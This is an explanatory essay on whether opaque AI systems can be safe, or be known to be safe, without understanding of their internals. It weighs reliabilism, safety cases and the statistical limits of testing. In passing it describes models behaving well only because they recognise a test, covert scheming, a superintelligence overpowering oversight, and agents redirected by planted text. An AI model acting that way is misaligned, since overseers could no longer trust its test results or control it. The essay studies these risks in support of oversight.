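# Can advanced AI be safe without its human overseers understanding how it achieves safety?

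## What the question asks

Most computer programs follow instructions that a programmer wrote. For the AI systems that now hold conversations, write software and carry out tasks on the internet, developers instead chose a structure, a body of data and a measure of good performance, and an automatic procedure then produced a very large set of numbers that does well by that measure. The developers can observe what the resulting system does, but they mostly cannot explain how it does it. A system is opaque when people can observe its behaviour but cannot follow its inner workings well enough to explain or predict that behaviour.

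Developers also rely on training to keep these systems from doing harm, by rewarding acceptable behaviour and penalising the rest. Can such training produce a system that reliably avoids harm when nobody knows how it does so? And could overseers, the people or bodies who decide whether anyone may train, use or stop a system, ever have good grounds for believing that it had? Philosophers, statisticians, computer scientists and biologists have all studied parts of this problem, but they often talk past one another because "understanding" and "safe" can each mean several things.

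### How training works

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. It takes in numbers that encode, for example, a sentence. It multiplies them by other numbers, called parameters or weights, adds up the results, applies some simple fixed functions, and repeats this through many layers. The final numbers represent a word or an action. Modern systems have billions or trillions of parameters, according to the online essay *Keep the Future Human*.

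Training starts from more or less random weights, so the first outputs are rubbish. The developer supplies examples and a score, usually a measure of error (the "loss") for which lower is better. Software then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would reduce the error, and moves the weight a little that way. Engineers call this gradient descent, and for a single weight *w* one step is

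*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* is the loss, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, and η is a small step size.

Suppose a network has a single weight, which multiplies its input by 2, and the right answer for an input of 3 is 12. The network outputs 6, so with squared error the loss is 36. The loss changes with the weight at a rate of 2 × (6 − 12) × 3 = −36, so a step size of 0.01 moves the weight from 2 to 2.36. The output becomes 7.08 and the loss falls to about 24. Further steps bring the weight close to 4, and anyone can see that the network multiplies by four. Nobody can read a network this way when it has billions of weights, each adjusted many times to fit largely unrelated examples.

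Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. They then adjust it by rewarding answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly, and much of the training against harmful behaviour happens at this stage. Developers may write a rule in plain English, such as one against helping with burglary, and score answers on whether they follow it, but they do not write the computation inside the network that makes it comply.

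Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that such systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his co-founder Chris Olah. A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, but cannot predict or easily explain the exact shape of the plant. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that our ability to create a system that performs some task "often far exceeds" our ability to understand how the system performs it. He contrasted this with bridges, planes and rockets, which engineers design part by part from known physical principles, so they can predict how these will behave across a wide range of circumstances.

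### Four things an overseer may understand

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, describe a recurring misunderstanding in *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). When told that nobody understands what goes on inside an AI, some engineers take this to mean that nobody knows how to train one. They are indignant, with some reason, because they know a great deal about training, though they may not have looked at any of an AI's weights in six months.

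The engineer and his critics have different things in mind, and there are at least four that an overseer might understand. The mechanism is the set of internal processes that produce the behaviour, and understanding it means knowing those processes well enough to predict what the system will do in new conditions. The training process is the data, the score and the procedure for adjusting weights. The pattern of behaviour is what the system does across some range of situations, whatever the cause. The safety argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence about the system to the conclusion that it is safe enough for some use.

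Hardly anyone in the field claims to fully understand the mechanism in large models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed in a 2023 briefing to the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, but Yudkowsky and Soares report in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* that researchers working on this problem at leading AI companies publicly contradicted the claim. Some partial understanding exists. Amodei reported in 2025 that his company had identified more than 30 million internal patterns corresponding to recognisable concepts in one medium-sized model, but guessed that even a small model may hold a billion or more.

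A person can have the other three kinds of understanding without understanding the mechanism, and noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is a simple enough example to check. The Cold Takes post *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* uses the game to illustrate training by search. The procedure starts with a random strategy, plays it against a copy of itself, changes a handful of moves at random until a new version beats the old one, and repeats. Suppose a programmer trains a small neural network in a similar way, instead of a list of moves. When training ends, she freezes the weights and writes a second program that plays the network through every game an opponent could bring about. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds one of two marks, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards, most of which never arise in legal play, and a laptop can check them in moments. Suppose the check shows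 that the network never loses.

She understands the training process, since she wrote it, and she knows exactly how the network behaves. She can argue that it will not lose because she has checked every possible game and it lost none. She may have no idea whether the weights contain anything like the rule "block two in a row" or a jumble of a thousand special cases, but her argument doesn't depend on knowing this.

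The example proves only that the four need not occur together. Her argument worked because she could test every case, which nobody can do with a language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-piece prompts. An overseer therefore sees a tiny sample of the model's behaviour and needs some reason to think the rest is similar. Understanding the mechanism could provide that reason, and much of the dispute is about whether anything else could.

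### Being safe and being known to be safe

No machine is safe in every respect and in all conceivable conditions. A workable definition is that a system is safe if it causes a stated kind of harm at a rate below a stated level over a stated range of conditions. Most arguments about whether a given system is safe are about which harm to consider, what rate is tolerable and which conditions of use to include.

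The tolerable failure rate depends on the stakes. Carlsmith observes that nobody asks a bridge to withstand nuclear attack, but that a laboratory storing a virus able to kill nearly everyone ought to withstand one. The rate also needs a unit, such as failures per system. Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind working on interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he tentatively suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. If a thousand separate systems each had safeguards of that quality, and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

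Some people reject the idea of a tolerable rate. Tamlyn Hunt, a philosopher who wants frontier AI development paused, pressed Jan Leike, then a head of safety research at OpenAI, on the need for near-perfect solutions. Leike replied that in the real world there are only "good enough" and "not good enough" solutions. In *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion piece for *Scientific American*, Hunt answered that a superintelligent system would find and exploit any hole, however small. His objection is serious, but it bears on *D* more than on ε. Unlike a bridge, a capable agent with harmful aims might look for or create the conditions in which it could act on them, so *D* has to include situations that the system itself brings about. The rate is then far harder to estimate, but still meaningful.

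Carlsmith focuses on one kind of harm, AI systems seeking power over people in ways nobody intended, and divides the job of preventing it into two parts. Designers must make the system behave acceptably on some set of inputs *X*, and they and other decision-makers must then keep the inputs inside *X*. The larger *X* is, the less safety depends on restricting the inputs. A mediocre system in a tightly controlled setting can therefore be safe even when a much better one, deployed without restrictions, is not.

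Whether a system is safe is a separate question from whether anyone is justified in believing that it is. An example that Carlsmith takes from the AI researcher Evan Hubinger shows the difference. Developers train a system to find its way out of mazes, and in every training maze a green arrow marks the exit. The system might learn to head for exits or to head for green arrows, and its behavior in the training mazes would be the same either way.

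Suppose training has produced the arrow-seeker, and every maze it will meet has an arrow at the exit. It will be perfectly reliable, even if its overseer wrongly thinks it is seeking the exit. Now suppose training has produced the exit-seeker, and somebody plans to use it in mazes where the arrow is not at the exit. It will do well there too, but an overseer who has watched it only in the training mazes has no good reason to be confident of that, because an arrow-seeker would have behaved the same way in them. Examining the mechanism might show which one it is. A single test in a maze with the arrow moved would also show this, if somebody thought to run it.

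The gap may widen as systems become more capable. Carlsmith and Amodei point out that a system with something to hide could behave well because it is being tested. Good results would then be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Philosophers also disagree about what counts as justification. Reliabilists, for instance, hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain that process.

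### The main positions

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that understanding is needed. They think anyone who grows a superhuman AI with present methods, and with present knowledge of what those methods produce, will lose control of it. Amodei is less categorical but leans the same way. He expects AI systems to be so capable and central to the economy and national security that he considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

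Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He now considers it one useful layer among several, and doubts that any method, internal or external, will be highly reliable against superintelligence without a substantial breakthrough.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks people overstate the importance of opacity. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), he notes that breeders shaped dogs for millennia without knowing any genetics, and argues that developers can likewise select AI systems for the behaviour they like. He grants that judging by surface features is "not without risk".

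Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is at the far end of the range. He thinks that full understanding of advanced AI is impossible and that control therefore fails. Of these positions, only his rests on a claimed impossibility result.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility claims

Yampolskiy (2019) sets out two claims in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*. Unexplainability means that for certain decisions of an intelligent system, no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that for certain decisions, no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. He restricts both claims to hard cases, especially superintelligent systems acting in novel and unrestricted domains, and says that a program for a game like tic-tac-toe is explainable and comprehensible.

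He illustrates unexplainability with a network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all hundred facts and their weights is accurate but useless. One that cites only the two most important facts is easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also counted and might have changed the outcome.

To turn this into a general result, he treats explanation as a form of compression. A useful explanation must be shorter than the full model but keep everything relevant to the decision, as lossless compression shortens a file without losing information. No lossless method can shorten every file. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings (for N = 3, eight against seven), so they cannot each have a different shorter version. He concludes that some decisions have no short and accurate explanation.

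Yampolskiy's counting argument is sound, but it establishes less than he wants. It shows that incompressible strings exist, not that any particular trained network, or any decision that matters for safety, is among them. His conclusion also depends heavily on requiring explanations to be 100% accurate. An engineer's account of why a bridge stands leaves out nearly everything about the bridge, but people can still rely on it when they drive across. Yampolskiy considers having the AI make only decisions that it can explain. He discourages this because the decisions would be worse, which might itself be dangerous. An overseer could still choose to accept that drawback, though it is possibly a serious one.

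He argues for incomprehensibility from the limits of the human mind. He says an ideal explanation is a proof that the decision was correct. For example, a chess program can justify giving up its queen by showing a forced checkmate in twelve moves. Such proofs can be too long for anyone to survey or too complex to grasp. Someone could rewrite a whole neural network as a giant tree of "if" statements, but reading it would not help people understand the network any better. He compares a superintelligence explaining itself to an adult telling a small child where babies come from, who must either simplify or fib.

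Some decisions of a much more intelligent system may well be beyond us. But "explanation" has changed its meaning between the examples. In the mortgage case it meant an account of how the network arrived at its answer, while in the chess case it meant a demonstration that the answer is right. One can check the forced mate without knowing how the program found it. The tic-tac-toe programmer had something close to this second sort of explanation, and if an overseer can get enough of it, an unreadable mechanism may not matter much. Some people who fear superintelligence are also less pessimistic about understanding it. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence to fire, which seemed ineffable for thousands of years until people worked out the chemistry.

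To conclude that an incomprehensible AI is uncontrollable, one must also assume that nobody can control what they do not understand. Hunt, drawing on a later paper by Yampolskiy, treats this assumption as nearly self-evident, writing that AI will be increasingly inscrutable "and thus uncontrollable". The assumption is false in the tic-tac-toe case. The dispute is mostly about whether it holds for powerful systems in an open world, which a theorem about compression cannot settle. Yampolskiy himself speaks in probabilities, and told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%.

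Carlsmith shares much of the worry but doubts that opacity is the root of it. He writes that mechanistic understanding "isn't the fundamental issue", since people who had it on some level might still be unable to predict an agent far more sophisticated than themselves. He also doesn't assume that past technologies became safe through understanding. He calls it an empirical question how much of that safety came from first principles and how much from trial and selection, and suggests looking at biology and at the time before advanced scientific understanding.

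## Whether trust needs an explanation

One argument for demanding an explanation is that an overseer should allow people to use a powerful AI system only if she has good grounds for believing it is safe, and that she has such grounds only if she can follow how the system produces its behaviour. Nobody can do this for a large neural network, so, on this argument, no overseer should allow people to use one. The argument is valid, and hardly anyone disputes that nobody can follow how large networks produce their behaviour. Most of the disagreement is about whether an overseer needs to follow this process to have good grounds for her belief.

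### Reliability as grounds for belief

Scientists who use computer simulations faced a similar problem before language models existed. A climate simulation carries out more steps of arithmetic than a person could check in a lifetime. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, call a process opaque to someone who cannot access and check all the steps that would justify its result. A programmer who knows her computer's circuits can account for every step of a program that prints "hello world", but nobody could do the same for most scientific computing. If justified belief required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing a weather forecast.

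Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by applying reliabilism to simulations, so that a belief about a result is justified if a reliable simulation produced it. A reliable process tends to produce many more true beliefs than false ones, so one lucky success doesn't make a process reliable. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, tomorrow's espresso will probably be good if a reliable machine made today's good one, but we can't say the same if a bad machine got lucky.

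In Goldman's version, the person need not know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think this is too permissive for science, so they also require the person to have reasons for calling it reliable, and the methods behind those reasons to be reliable too. For example, a simulation of racial segregation that starts by placing people at random is worthless if its random-number generator isn't random. Each method therefore depends on another, and they admit they cannot say where the chain ends.

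They list four sources of such reasons:

- Verification and validation: engineers check that the program solves its equations correctly, and that the results agree with measurements.
- Robustness analysis: researchers build models with different structures and see whether the same result appears in all of them. One team compared a simulation of an influenza-like epidemic that represented individual Italians with another that divided the population into map cells.
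- The record of past successes and failures.
- Expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own.

These sources carry over to language models only in part. People write a simulation's equations in advance, usually from a theory of the thing simulated, and can verify the program against them. Nobody has an equation for how a language model should answer a question about household poisons. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when developers have trained them on much the same text, because they may share faults. The remaining sources are the track record, the experts and comparison with observed behaviour.

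In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the theory to medicine, though they grant that some of the sources need adjusting for AI. They imagine a system called dose-AI, which calculates chemotherapy doses by a method no doctor can follow. They argue that if dose-AI is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing its recommended dose is right.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanation tools solve the problem. Suppose one program diagnoses cancer from a skin photograph, and a second draws a heat map of the parts of the photograph that led to the diagnosis. The doctor now has to trust the heat map, and the second program may be as opaque as the first. This is a fair warning, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of their view. By their own standard, an opaque tool can justify beliefs if it is reliable, and somebody could test this one by altering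 the highlighted parts of the photograph to see whether the diagnosis changes. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* (*Hastings Center Report*) argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of a system and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Durán and Jongsma also say at one point that transparency is necessary for reliability, though not sufficient. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reasonably ask how this is consistent with Durán and Jongsma's claim that trust doesn't require transparency.

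Durán and Jongsma argue that an algorithm's reliability justifies believing its output but doesn't settle how to act on it. Suppose an algorithm correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, and another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the algorithm, and both are putting safety first. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, similarly argues that trust involves a decision to act, which depends on people's interests and their tolerance for risk. On his view, even a good record and a clear explanation may not be enough for trust.

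With dose-AI, a doctor can make that decision case by case before acting on a recommendation. When an AI agent acts by itself, its overseer has to make the decision once, in advance, for cases she hasn't seen. A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, makes a similar distinction. It finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability.

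### Aspirin

Defenders of opaque systems often point out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and doctors gave it for pain and fever because patients felt better. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and inflammation. Prostaglandins also help protect the stomach lining, so his discovery explained why the drug made some patients' stomachs bleed.

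Trials then established that aspirin had a benefit unrelated to pain. A trial reported in 1988, of about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, found that a month of daily aspirin cut deaths from heart and blood-vessel disease by about a fifth. Because a trial like this compares patients who got the drug with similar patients who did not, it can show that the drug saves lives even if everyone involved is wrong about why.

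Trials had not revealed aspirin's danger to children, however. Reye's syndrome is a rare and often fatal illness of the brain and liver that can follow influenza or chickenpox. From about 1980, American investigators compared children who had the syndrome with similar children who didn't, and found that the first group was much more likely to have taken aspirin. Doctors stopped giving it to most children, and the syndrome almost disappeared. An ordinary trial was unlikely to detect this danger. If a side effect occurs in one child in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that a trial in which 10,000 children take the drug will include no cases.

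Aspirin supports the reliabilists up to a point. Doctors in 1950 had good grounds for believing that it relieved pain, because they had seen it do so, but poor grounds for believing that it was safe for a feverish child, because nobody had established that by observation. Vane discovered how aspirin works years before the warnings about Reye's syndrome, but his discovery didn't lead anyone to predict the risk, and researchers still don't fully understand the connection between the drug and the syndrome.

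A convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much of a cancerous breast as possible, because their theory of the disease implied that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. An overseer could make the same mistake by approving an AI system because of a plausible explanation of how it works.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

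A process that is reliable in one place or period can be unreliable in another. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that rates how serious a patient's cancer is. One postcode contains a toxic factory, so the algorithm correctly rates doubtful cases there as serious. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm keeps referring people from that postcode for surgery they don't need. The mistake may go unnoticed, because it is hard to tell after surgery that a tumour would have been harmless.

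Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would expose the error. A randomised trial requires no knowledge of the mechanism, so their example is an argument for testing again, and better. But somebody has to know when to test again, and an explanation might help with that. An overseer who knew that the algorithm relied on postcodes would know to check what had changed in them. One who knew only the algorithm's success rate would have to watch for any change that might affect it, or repeat the trial on a fixed schedule and accept the errors in between.

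Rich Caruana and colleagues studied a neural network that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others, and in the records they did die less often. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to treat less urgently would have withdrawn the care that made their risk lower. Further testing on the same records would only have confirmed the network's accuracy. Caruana and colleagues chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. But reading it would have been little use if they hadn't already known that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

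Véliz and colleagues mention another advantage of aspirin, which is that it works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they take in new data. A drug also acts the same way whether or not it is being tested, although trial designers conceal from patients who is getting the real pill because patients respond to their expectations. A capable AI model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Goldman's reasoning about espresso assumes that the machine makes the same coffee whether or not it is being tested.

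Unexplained successes can also accumulate as people discover that something works, put off finding out why, and build on it anyway. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls the result "intellectual debt." One drug with an unknown mechanism may be manageable, but ten taken together include 45 pairs and 120 groups of three that might interact, and nobody runs a trial for each. Doctors who know that two drugs both thin the blood can foresee the danger of combining them without a trial.

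AI systems can combine in a similar way. Suppose a company uses one opaque model to write software and another to review it, and each lets through 1% of serious mistakes. If their failures are independent, one mistake in 10,000 gets past both. If the reviewer overlooks exactly the mistakes that the writer lets through, the figure is one in 100. The company cannot tell from the two separate track records which figure is right. It could measure the failure rate of the pair directly, but would have to repeat the measurement whenever it replaced either model. Knowing something about why each model fails would mean much less testing.

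### Other people's minds

Mark Bailey, who teaches at the US National Intelligence University, argued in *The Conversation* in 2023 that trust depends on predictability and shared norms. People can usually predict what others will do and expect them to follow certain rules, but he thinks an opaque AI gives them no basis for either expectation. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, replied that human minds are opaque too.

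He has a point, because passengers don't inspect a pilot's neurons, and people are often wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards without realising it. Durán and Jongsma cite John Zerilli and colleagues, who reject the assumption that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions, and who see no reason to hold medical AI to a higher standard.

But people have a lot of evidence about one another that doesn't come from examining brains. Human brains are built similarly, and nearly everyone feels hunger, pain and fear, so someone who has known a few hundred people has a fair idea of how a stranger will react to a threat or a bribe. It is much less clear that we can generalize from people to a language model that writes like a person, or from one model to its successor. People also have long experience of the ways they let each other down. Banks, for example, have seen enough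 embezzlement to know why two employees should be present when the vault opens.

In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) examines the same reply from the standpoint of computer security. A colleague who approves a software change may have to answer questions about it, testify in court or lose his job. When an AI agent approves the change, nobody is responsible unless someone assigned responsibility beforehand. People also work slowly enough for meetings and audits to keep up. An outsider has to deceive an employee to mislead him, but may be able to redirect an AI agent by planting text in a document it reads. Colleagues learn to read each other's hesitations, while present AI systems sound about equally fluent whether or not they have good grounds for what they write.

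Dykstra doesn't claim that relying on people is safe, and he mentions insider threats and groupthink. Still, his comparison shows why Downes's reply is less conclusive than it seems. If opacity alone ruled out trust, nobody could trust a doctor. But people trust doctors because of shared biology, long experience and the threat of being struck off, and an AI system doesn't gain these just by being similarly opaque.

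Institutions could supply some of what is missing. Dykstra proposes that whoever relies on a system they partly understand should:

- state the scope of that understanding and its assumptions;
- provide evidence that others can inspect;
- name the people responsible;
- record what remains unknown;
- give people enough information to intervene;
- revise all of this as the system changes.

These requirements are sensible, although he offers no trial showing that they prevent harm. They might partly replace professional accountability, but they cannot make a model resemble its overseers.

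### What a decision-maker still has to grasp

If an overseer may sometimes approve a system without understanding its mechanism, she must presumably understand something else. Safety engineers often put the grounds for approval into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the past, a good safety case was a sign that its writers understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this is no longer true, because companies are in a hurry and AI can now write a coherent document that nobody really understands.

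They propose that a decision-maker show an adequate understanding of four things: the safety argument and its evidence, the system in its surroundings, the decision and the consequences if it is wrong, and the reasons for considering this decision rather than an alternative. A poor grasp of the last can undermine the other three, since someone may understand a strong safety argument that addresses the wrong question. The list does not include the model's mechanism as a separate item.

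For each of the four, the decision-maker has to demonstrate five abilities. Barrett and colleagues devised tests for an invented company, RobotCorp, and these are some of them:

| Ability | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Explain | Describe the system to a colleague without notes, then answer questions for 15 minutes |
| Reason | With the safety case closed, work out how the AI's actions could lead to each kind of harm |
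| Predict | Foresee the effect of a change that an expert has kept secret, such as halving the number of human reviewers |
| Challenge | Find the errors that an expert has planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are |
| Revise | Suppose a key measurement proves unreliable, and identify the smallest repair that would restore the argument |

It is harder to bluff through these tests than to sign the last page of a document. A decision-maker doesn't need to master every detail, but she must give reasons whenever she relies on someone else's understanding.

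She also keeps a register of what she doesn't understand. Each entry records how well she grasps the item and whether her decision depends on grasping it. If it doesn't, Barrett and colleagues call the gap "felicitous ignorance" and accept it. If it does, she must close the gap, justify relying on someone else, or decline to decide.

RobotCorp makes robots that work beside people, and its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write their software. The team began with a published safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. That case covered use inside Google, under Google's oversight. Its reviewers took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion of damage, but RobotCorp wanted to keep damage below $10 million. The team therefore added checks on the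 code and physical safeguards on the robots. It also narrowed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in these controls and gather evidence about them.

In the register, the team member who examined the system classed Gemini's internal architecture as "felicitous ignorance". This is defensible if the controls work regardless of what happens inside the model, as a physical safeguard might stop a robot arm no matter who wrote its software. But another member recorded that he understood the performance of the oversight controls only in outline, although the decision depended on it. Not understanding the architecture is harmless here only if somebody has good evidence about the controls, and the team had no evidence of how well the new ones would perform. It also left unresolved the objection that an AI might act faster than its overseers could respond.

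Barrett and colleagues also sketched how the method would apply to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. A major part of that argument is that a misaligned superintelligence would overpower human oversight. If so, an overseer could not excuse her ignorance of the mechanism by saying that the controls would hold. Barrett and colleagues suggest that it may be useful to know that we cannot understand a highly advanced AI, presumably because this can be a reason to refuse approval.

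There is little evidence for the method. Four people, supported by a team leader and the method's developer, spent 12 weeks playing the parts of experts and decision-makers. They wrote the tests but never gave them to anyone, so nobody knows whether people who pass make better decisions. The team reports that the method improved RobotCorp's design. This is plausible, but no second group worked with an ordinary safety case for comparison.

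In a large organisation, a chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the executive could show that this chain deserves her confidence. One of their tests is to ask her what she would do if she learned that the people she had relied on did not understand the risk either.

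## What testing from outside can show

An executive who doubts her advisers' understanding could ask for test results instead. Testing a system from outside means giving it tasks, judging what it does and counting the failures, without examining how it works. How much this can establish can mostly be worked out by arithmetic, and the simplest case is a test with no failures.

### The rule of three

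Suppose a system causes some harm with probability *p* each time it does a task, and that the tasks are independent. The chance of no harm in one task is 1 − *p*, so the chance of no harm in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen *n* clean tasks can ask how large *p* could be before such a result had less than a 5% chance of happening. The answer is the *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

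Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tasks without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, she needs about three million tasks without a failure.

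Running three million tests of a chatbot is feasible if a program can grade the answers, but a harm rate of one in a million may still be too high. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, one harm per million messages would mean 2,500 harms a day. To show that there is less than one a day, a tester would need about 7.5 billion trials without a harm, which equals three days of ChatGPT's traffic.

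A good system can also fail such a test. A system that averages exactly one harmful failure per million tasks has only a 5% chance of completing three million without one. That chance is 22% for a system twice as safe and 74% for one ten times as safe. The tester can plan to allow one failure, but then needs about 4.7 million tasks to support the same claim.

### Aircraft and driverless cars

The best-known safety target for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked through a similar case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They required a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight,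 which implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. With 10,000 copies of the system running at once, testers would still wait 114 years on average to see the first failure, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

Butler and Finelli also considered running the tests faster than real time. This helps little with flight-control software, which handles ten or more inputs a second. But if a system normally received only one input a day, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years of testing would shrink to about 16 months. A chatbot is more like the second system, since testers can run thousands of copies and needn't wait for users to type. However, somebody has to decide whether each answer was acceptable, which Butler and Finelli say often takes longer than producing it. Faster testing also helps less with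 an AI agent that works for days on one task.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American traffic deaths then ran at about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate.

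### An even chance of lasting as long again

The rule of three says which failure rates are hard to reconcile with a clean test. An overseer may care more about the chance that something will go wrong next. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated this for an observer with almost no prior knowledge, who begins by treating every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives her a probability density of *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀) for λ. If the rate is λ, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). Averaging this over all the possible rates gives

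P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the result is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give her only an even chance of another thousand, and a one in ten chance of 9,000 more. This sounds less reassuring than the rule of three but agrees with it, since the same density puts 95% of her belief on failure rates below 3/*t*₀.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that nobody starts out knowing nothing about a system, so they asked what an engineer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that it had an even chance of running for a million hours without one. In one of their examples, she has to be 46% confident of this before the test begins, so most of her final confidence comes from her prior belief and the test adds only four percentage points.

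Regulators have in effect accepted this. The billion-hour target excluded software faults, and the guidelines for certifying airliner software set no numerical failure rate, because no available method could show with enough confidence that a program met one. The guidelines rely on good engineering practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini thought that practice and documentation were not enough, and that even if such a program were that reliable, nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time.

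### When the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that each test is an independent sample of real use, and that the system doesn't change and behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. Each of these assumptions can fail for language models.

The tester's bound assumes that her trials are independent. Suppose the three million trials consist of 10,000 questions, each asked 300 times. If the harm depended entirely on the question, she would learn nothing by repeating it, and would in effect have only 10,000 trials. Her bound would then be three in 10,000, 300 times weaker than she thought. Asking each question only once is also risky, because a model's answers vary. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when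 it always chose the likeliest next word. When it instead chose each word at random in proportion to its probability, and the researchers collected 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

Small changes in wording can also greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For a question about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama's chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. A tester who tried only the original wording would have underestimated the risk from the worst paraphrase by a factor of about two million.

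A test may also contain the wrong mixture of cases. Researchers use the term distribution shift when the conditions of use differ from those in which developers trained or tested a system. Suppose one test question in a thousand concerns drug doses, but one real question in ten does. Three million tests without a failure then include only 3,000 about doses, so the failure rate on those questions could be as high as one in 1,000. Since they make up a tenth of real use, the overall rate could be one in 10,000, a hundred times the rate the tester thought she had ruled out. If no situation is more than *k* times as common in use as in testing, the bound becomes 3*k*/*n*. If a situation never occurs in testing, the tests give no bound on failures in that situation. Some users also look for weak spots, repeating and rephrasing a request until the model complies.

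OpenAI has tried to narrow this gap by testing new models on old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would commit 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and froze the forecasts before looking at how it had behaved in use. Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, as judged by another OpenAI model.

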